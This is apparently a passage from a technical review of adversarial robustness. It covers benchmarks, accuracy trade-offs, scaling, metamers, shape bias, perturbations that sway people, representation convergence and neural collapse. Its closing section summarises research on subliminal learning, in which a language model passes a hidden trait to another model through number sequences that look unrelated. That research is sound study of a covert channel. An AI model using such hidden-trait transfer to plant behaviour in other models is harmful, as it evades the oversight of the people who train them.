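*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks. As of July 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. Sajjad Amini and colleagues achieved this in 2024 with MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. A vision transformer from Wu, Song and colleagues, described in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, comes within a third of a percentage point of that score and is more accurate on clean images.

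| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The 2017 figure comes from 20-step PGD and the others from AutoAttack, which is stronger, so the table slightly understates the progress.

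RobustBench's top entry for ImageNet at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 62.12 per cent. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0 per cent on a subset of 5,000 images. RobustBench had no entries newer than 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it, so it may not include the best results.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Training against attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network on these images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks that had the same architecture, and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources, so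 differences in training recipes account for some of the gap.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One measurement, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of $d$ other, weak measurements is the sum of a small signal $\eta y$ and random noise with standard deviation 1.

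Averaging the $d$ weak measurements reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 of them and $\eta = 0.03$, the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.06 can turn every $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$, and the average is then almost always wrong. The strong measurement still gives the same answer after such a small change, but a classifier that uses it alone is right only 95 per cent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy.

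The proof assumes that no robust measurement identifies the class almost perfectly. Photographs may well allow such a measurement, since people label them accurately without relying on faint patterns. Some researchers therefore dispute that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is necessary. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a different definition of robustness could reconcile the two.

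Experiments have weakened the case for a fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but have not settled it. *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers on ImageNet but lowered that of convolutional networks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that larger models became more accurate under adversarial training, though a significant gap remained. In the transformer experiments of Wu and colleagues, giving more weight to the robustness term in the TRADES loss cut clean accuracy from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent without improving robust accuracy. Some of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from the training recipe. But the best ordinary networks score 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and no robust network has matched that.

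### Less transfer, and features that people recognise

Attacks transfer less well between robust networks than between ordinary ones. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary wide CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on an independently trained copy, the copy's accuracy fell to 0 per cent. When both networks were robust, the copy's accuracy fell only to 64.2 per cent.

They also concluded that larger robust networks share fewer attacks, since the narrow version of the network kept only 57.7 per cent accuracy under transferred attacks. But the narrow network was already less accurate without any attack. Transferred attacks lowered its accuracy by 21.7 points and the wide network's by 23.1. Those drops are 67 per cent of the drop caused by direct seven-step attacks for the narrow network and 62 per cent for the wide one. By this measure, the benefit of size is small, and the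 training method matters much more.

Robust networks also respond to patterns that people can see. An ordinary network's gradient with respect to an image looks like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues found that a robust network's gradient tends to follow the edges and other visible parts of the object. When attacks on robust networks were allowed to make large changes to an image, they produced pictures that resembled the wrong class.

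Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined the features inside the network in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They took the list of numbers $R(x)$ that a network computes for an image just before its class scores. Starting from an unrelated image or from noise, they then searched for an input $x'$ with nearly the same list:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| R(x') - R(x) \|_2$$

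The result was recognisably the same picture as $x$ for a robust network but looked nothing like $x$ for an ordinary one, even though the ordinary network represented the two images almost identically.

Adversarial training makes a network's features more recognisable to people, but a network that resembles human vision in other respects need not be robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between alignment with human vision and robustness to AutoAttack.

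### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved simply because the networks and datasets are too small. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, made by generative models of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it becomes

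$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. For 316 million weights and 100 million images, the formula gives a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of about 74 per cent. With unlimited weights and images, only the 0.48 remains, which corresponds to about 90 per cent.

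Progress towards that ceiling is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first two terms takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, which means more than 350 times the computation. The group estimates that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with more than $10^{21}$ for their record network. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

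To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network had got wrong. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. The group classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

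An attack at 8/255 on a robust network can alter a small, blurry picture of a horse so much that people no longer call it a horse. Attacks with the same budget on ordinary networks rarely do this. Some of the robust network's remaining errors are therefore reasonable answers to altered pictures. When the group removed these invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

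The close match between the two 90 per cent figures may be partly luck. The formula extrapolates far beyond any experiment, and the study had only three human participants. The attacks were also aimed at the network, not the participants. The network's clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before the attack, so some were probably already hard to classify. The invalid images show that 100 per cent accuracy is the wrong target, but they do not show exactly how high accuracy can go.

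Later work has mostly confirmed that scale improves robustness, but it takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues raised their transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31 to 74.97 per cent by using a larger model and training it for five times as long. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned web images. They saved computation by training first on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. In a smaller test, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training from the start to a model that links images with text, and reports robustness on ImageNet about 20 per cent higher than that of earlier models of this kind.

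*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust unless they had received explicit safety training.

### What an explanation has to account for

Adversarial training made the wide network of Mądry and colleagues far more robust without changing its architecture or dataset. The number of pixels and the network's design therefore cannot by themselves explain why ordinary networks fail almost completely under attack, and the training objective must matter too.

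Yet changing the training objective has not removed the weakness. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack. If people would also misread the images behind roughly 10 of those 25 percentage points, a theory still has to explain about 15. It should also explain why robustness takes so much data and computation, and why robust networks assign smaller regions of image space to each class and show less superposition (packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions).

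The example of Tsipras and colleagues connects two of the side effects. A network that gives up many faint clues loses some accuracy, and the clues it keeps are strong enough for people to see. But the example assumes that the faint clues exist and predict the label, so experiments are needed to test whether real photographs contain them.

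## How a network's judgements differ from a person's

To call a network's vision alien is to make a claim that experiments can test: the network and a person disagree about which differences between images matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, separate two kinds of disagreement. Excessive sensitivity means that the network's answer changes when a person's does not. Excessive invariance means that the network's answer stays the same when a person's changes. If $f$ is the classifier, $h$ a person's judgement, and $x$ and $x'$ two images, the two failures are

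$$f(x') \neq f(x),\; h(x') = h(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x') = f(x),\; h(x') \neq h(x)$$

A single image can show both failures. Suppose a network labels an altered picture of a pig an airliner. Its answer has changed from the one it gave for the original picture, though both show a pig, and now matches the one it gives for a photograph of an airliner, though that shows something else. Attacks that make only small changes start from the original picture of the pig, so they reveal only the first failure.

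To study what a classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network whose every step can be reversed. For each image it computes as many numbers as the image contains, uses 1,000 of them as ImageNet class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but produced exactly the class scores of the first. The network classified images about as well as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent against 28.7. A gradient search found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the usual loss function, which trains a network to find enough evidence to get the label right but not to use the rest.

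Training a network to resist small changes to an image can make it miss changes that matter to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered an image's class according to human labellers, but adversarially trained networks kept their original answers. Some of those networks had been proven to give the same answer after any change of that size, so they were certain to misclassify the altered images.

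### Fooling images

In an extreme form of invariance, a network gives a confident answer to an image that shows nothing at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images by artificial evolution. Their program repeatedly picked an image, altered it at random, and kept the result if the network scored it higher for some class than any earlier image. One version altered pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. Another altered a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

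An MNIST network assigned digits to both kinds of image, static and patterns, with 99.99 per cent confidence within 50 generations. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59 per cent, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image it scored above 99 per cent. For the patterns, its median confidence reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

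Many of the patterns contain some feature of their class. The "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. When the group deleted copies of a repeated element, confidence often fell a little, so the network was adding up local clues without requiring them to form an object. Different networks also respond to some of the same clues. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

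Nguyen and colleagues then added a "fooling image" class and retrained. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this did not help. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell to 11.7 per cent, but the network had partly learned the style of the pattern generator: it put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of generator into the new class. The group's explanation is that a classifier must divide the whole of image space among its classes, so each class receives huge regions far from any training image. (Noise images that CLIP, a model linking images with text, accepts as members of a class are a more recent case.)

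Researchers disagree about whether people can see what the network responds to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often guess the machine's label for fooling images and for some perturbed ones. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this success to educated guessing, in which people used colour and other superficial features to choose among a few answer options. With better controls, agreement between people and the network fell nearly to chance.

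### Metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they searched for inputs that give a network nearly the same internal response as a natural image, but they did this at many stages of the network, always started from noise, and measured how well people recognised the results.

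They tested ten object-recognition networks on two groups of about 20 people, who chose among 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early stages well, but at the last stages they did little better than the 6 per cent expected from guessing. The networks classified these metamers just like the originals. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks became similarly unrecognisable and sounded like noise. Human-supplied labels are not the cause, since networks trained without them gave much the same result.

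Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all the visual networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, whereas adversarial perturbations often exploit something that networks share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading, finding that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable even when they are matched at late layers.

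The search method also affects what a metamer looks like. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that leave a late layer's response unchanged. Other networks recognised these images far more often than ordinary metamers. Noise-like metamers therefore prove that a network is insensitive to certain differences between images, but they may not represent the full range of those differences.

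Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Training on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how robust a network was to adversarial examples and how recognisable its metamers were.

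### Texture and shape

If networks add up local clues, they should favour an object's surface over its outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. The measure, called shape bias, is

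$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent and the four convolutional networks between 17 and 43.

The training images explain part of this. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70 per cent of ImageNet images, so local clues are often enough on ImageNet. The group then repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81 per cent.

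Several newer models come close to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87 per cent for its largest model, ViT-22B. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) converted three text-to-image generators into classifiers, and all of them reached the human range.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
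| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 81% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Parti, Stable Diffusion and Imagen (generators) | 92%, 93% and 99% |

The change is uneven. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases among the vision-language models tested. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds in a small-scale test that standard image networks still favour texture.

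The test has faults. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" half of an image often retains colour and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. It concludes that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows that outlines remain in the texture cues. Another fault is that the formula discards every answer that matches neither cue. Together with the patch experiment, these criticisms suggest that networks differ from people more in relying on small parts instead of the whole object than in preferring texture to shape.

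Texture bias does not account for the metamers either. When Feather and colleagues made metamers from networks trained on repainted images, people found them just as hard to recognise.

### Attacks on people

People do not see what networks see, but adversarial attacks can work on them too. Wiyatno and colleagues cite a brief-viewing experiment in which Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked people with perturbations transferred from networks, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed targeted perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255. People could notice a change of this size, but with time to look they still saw the original object.

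Thirty-eight people saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the team added the same perturbations to images upside down. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images.

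People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and participant numbers. It puts the rise in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points, a moderate effect (Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the spread between participants, was 0.66).

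Such errors could arise because the perturbation hides an important part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both options were wrong. They might alter a picture of an aeroplane to make networks answer "dog", then ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the targeted class significantly more often than chance. Damage to the image alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

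Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made much smaller changes to the images, altering each pixel by at most 2 to 16 levels. In their most telling experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For instance, one version of an omelette was altered to make a network label it "cat", and the other to make the network label it "truck". In some trials people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture could not produce the right answer in both kinds of trial.

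When people chose between two nearly identical pictures, they picked the one that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the four perturbation budgets. Even at 2 levels, half the usual ImageNet budget, they picked it 52 per cent of the time, a reliable but small effect ($d$ = 0.18). But when people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

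### The missing gradient

All these experiments tested people on perturbations designed to fool networks, since nobody can compute a brain's gradient. Comparing the results with those of attacks computed from a network's own weights therefore overstates human robustness by an unknown amount. Metamer experiments have the same problem, because people may have invariances of their own that nobody knows how to find.

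One way to make the comparison fairer is to test the network, like the people, on perturbations made using other models. Veerabadran and colleagues did this, and at 2 levels the network chose the targeted option 85.3 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for people. The comparison is still uneven, because the target network resembles the source networks far more than a brain does, so attacks should transfer to it more easily.

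Adversarially trained networks seem to be a better stand-in for the brain than ordinary ones, so they should allow a fairer test of whether adversarial perturbations also change people's judgements. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50 networks to compute perturbations, then asked people to sort the perturbed images into nine kinds of animal after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, while those from an adversarially trained network changed about 90 per cent of people's answers. When perturbations were designed to produce a particular answer, people gave that answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

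This is the best evidence that earlier experiments underestimated human sensitivity, but it comes from large perturbations. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, the largest allowed would change each colour value by about 20 levels, five times the usual ImageNet limit of 4. Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because random noise of the same size does not disrupt people's perception, and blending in a real picture of the target class to the same extent had no effect. Even so, people needed a perturbation about twice as large as another robust network did.

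The correct label for an altered picture is also hard to define. If most people call the picture a dog, it is unclear who could rule that it is still a frog. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this difficulty by treating an unhurried viewer's judgement as the truth, but by that standard an unhurried viewer can never be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same difficulty with their invalid CIFAR-10 images, which misled people who had plenty of time. They take this as a sign that making networks more human-like would not solve the problem.

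Brain recordings offer a more direct test. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measured how strongly small, chosen image changes affect neurons in a high-level visual area of the primate brain. Individual neurons were more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks, and small changes that strongly affected them seemed to exist for any starting image. The paper leaves open whether recognition as a whole is stable, and how it could be if its components are not. A search guided by people's answers instead of gradients could help settle this, and *MAME* already uses such feedback to look for human metamers.

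On metamers, Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system need not have so many invariances peculiar to it, because changes in training and architecture greatly reduced those of their networks. This makes it less likely that people share the problem, but doesn't rule it out. The evidence supports a difference of degree, since perturbations made for networks push people's judgements in the same direction, but much more weakly. Nobody has shown whether a perturbation within the usual size limits can reliably change the answer of someone who has time to look.

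### Ordinary questions that models still get wrong

Current models also differ from people when no one is attacking them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models, most released in the second half of 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8 per cent.

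A language model attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second model gave almost the same figure. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by only 3.1 points on these questions, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following ones.

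Both kinds of disagreement have loose counterparts here. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model gave the familiar solution to a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that changed the answer. When one of the 12 best models got part of a set wrong, it usually failed only one of the four variants, though all four were written to be equally hard.

The benchmark exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8 per cent correctly, fewer than the best models. The pattern of difficulty is more informative than the totals. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84 per cent, and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76 per cent, while the order was reversed for models.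 Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

The gap between people and networks widens when a task requires looking repeatedly, such as tracing a path or counting connected regions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on 85 such questions, and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent.

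## Other behaviours that recur across architectures and datasets

Metamers differ from one network to another, but many other properties recur in networks trained separately. Some of these appear almost wherever researchers look, while others depend heavily on two models having started from the same weights. This distinction matters for adversarial examples because they transfer between networks that have no weights in common.

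### Matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four slightly modified copies of AlexNet on ImageNet, each from different random weights. The copies ended with almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. To find out whether they had also learned the same features, the group ran the same images through two copies and correlated the outputs of their units:

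$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_j}$$

Here $X_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the first network, $Y_j$ is the output of unit $j$ in the same layer of the second network, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so the group searched the whole layer for each unit's best match.

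The best pairs had correlations near 1, and the image patches that activated them most strongly looked alike. The worst had correlations of about 0.3, so some units had no real counterpart. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. When each unit could have only one partner, some units lost a good match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one uses six units for faces and the other uses five, one of the six has no partner.

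These networks shared an architecture and a dataset, but similar features also appear when both differ. In the essay *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a general but speculative claim, which they called universality. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of networks, defines universality as a pattern that repeats across different networks. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah gives CLIP as further evidence, because its early layers contain many of the features found in other vision models, although other parts of it are very different.

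The likeliest reason is that edges and simple textures help with almost any visual task, while later features depend more on what the network has to do. Similar edge detectors occur in animal brains too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite an experiment that fits this account. Its authors joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple learned map. The combination worked well even when one network had trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, and early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. (Researchers also dispute whether single neurons are the right unit to compare, a practice that Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give some support.)

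### Comparing whole representations

Pairing units becomes awkward when networks have different sizes or take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network treats as similar. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes. For each input $i$, they found the $k$ other inputs with the most similar lists, then counted how many of these neighbours two networks $A$ and $B$ had in common:

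$$s(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in network $A$, and $n$ is the number of inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks, while unrelated networks score about $k/n$. The measure can also compare a vision model with a language model if the first receives pictures and the second their captions.

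Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. On Wikipedia pictures and captions, language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasons include that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation.

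Later work has narrowed this claim considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger models can score higher on similarity without being more alike. Some measures compare all the relations among inputs at once, and the score expected by chance on these measures rises with the number of dimensions in a layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs (144 for two 12-layer models, 6,400 for two 80-layer models).

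The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data rarely exceed, and the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

This correction reduced the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a popular global measure, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

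Another weakness of the nearest-neighbour measure is that its score can depend on the size of the pool of images and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested larger pools. In the usual pool of 1,024 pairs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be only loosely similar, because the pool contains nothing closer. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 in this pool with ten neighbours, so they agreed on about 1.35 of the ten on average. With 15 million candidates, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. Vision and language models apparently share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

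*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours cover a smaller region as the pool grows. Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement when they let the neighbourhood grow with the pool. But the region also shrinks when two vision models are compared, and their agreement largely held, so scale cannot account for the whole difference.

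It is also unclear whether language models still become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow this trend when reasoning tests measure their ability, though the trend partly continues on tests closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that language and vision models still agree much less than models of the same kind do.

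*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the shared structure extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models had in common. More capable models shared more links, just as they shared more neighbours. Both trends weakened as the researchers required closer agreement on distances.

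*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for convergence under ideal conditions. It studies networks that learn by predicting one view of something from another. If pictures and text depict the same world, and the training pairs link the same states of it, the two learning problems have the same solution up to a rotation. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which would help explain why the match is only partial.

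### Shared mistakes

Two accurate classifiers will agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore measured whether they fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies of two observers, and $c$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, then

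$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Two observers who are each right on 90 per cent of images should, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of them. If they agree in this way on 91 per cent, $\kappa$, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. Convolutional networks with different architectures made highly consistent errors, but agreement between networks and people was little better than chance.

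A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and colleagues, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found the same pattern in a wider range of models, including some trained without labels. Models trained on much larger datasets often made errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained. Shared training images and a common reliance on local clues could each produce such errors, but these comparisons do not separate the two causes.

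Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Two models guessing independently among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

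### Neural collapse

Classifiers with very different designs also end up with the same arrangement of classes in their last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of networks on seven image datasets and continued well past the point where the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four things happened together:

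- The last-layer representations of all training images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, moved to equal lengths and equal angles from one another.
- The weights that compute each class score lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which chooses the class with the nearest average.

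The number of classes fixes the angle. Take $C$ vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is zero, so

$$0 = C + C(C-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. No set of ten vectors can have a wider angle between every pair.

Later mathematical work explains the symmetry by assuming that training can move the last-layer representations anywhere. With common loss functions, a penalty on large values, and equal numbers of examples per class, the collapsed arrangement gives the lowest loss. When class sizes are unequal, the representations of classes with very few examples can crowd together instead.

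Neural collapse therefore results more from the training objective than from anything networks learn about images. A digit classifier and a ten-class photograph classifier can reach the same arrangement. Papyan and colleagues also found that networks became somewhat harder to attack as the collapse proceeded. But the collapse concerns the training images, and a network can still place a slightly altered image near the wrong class average.

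### Traits that pass through number sequences

The other two behaviours arise from fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they named subliminal learning. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy, the student, on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl.

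The effect can be large, but it depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3 per cent of the time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. A student trained using LoRA with only one direction per matrix named the cat 87 per cent of the time.

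Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer by the shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change $\Delta_T$. Its outputs then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own change is

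$$\Delta_S = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

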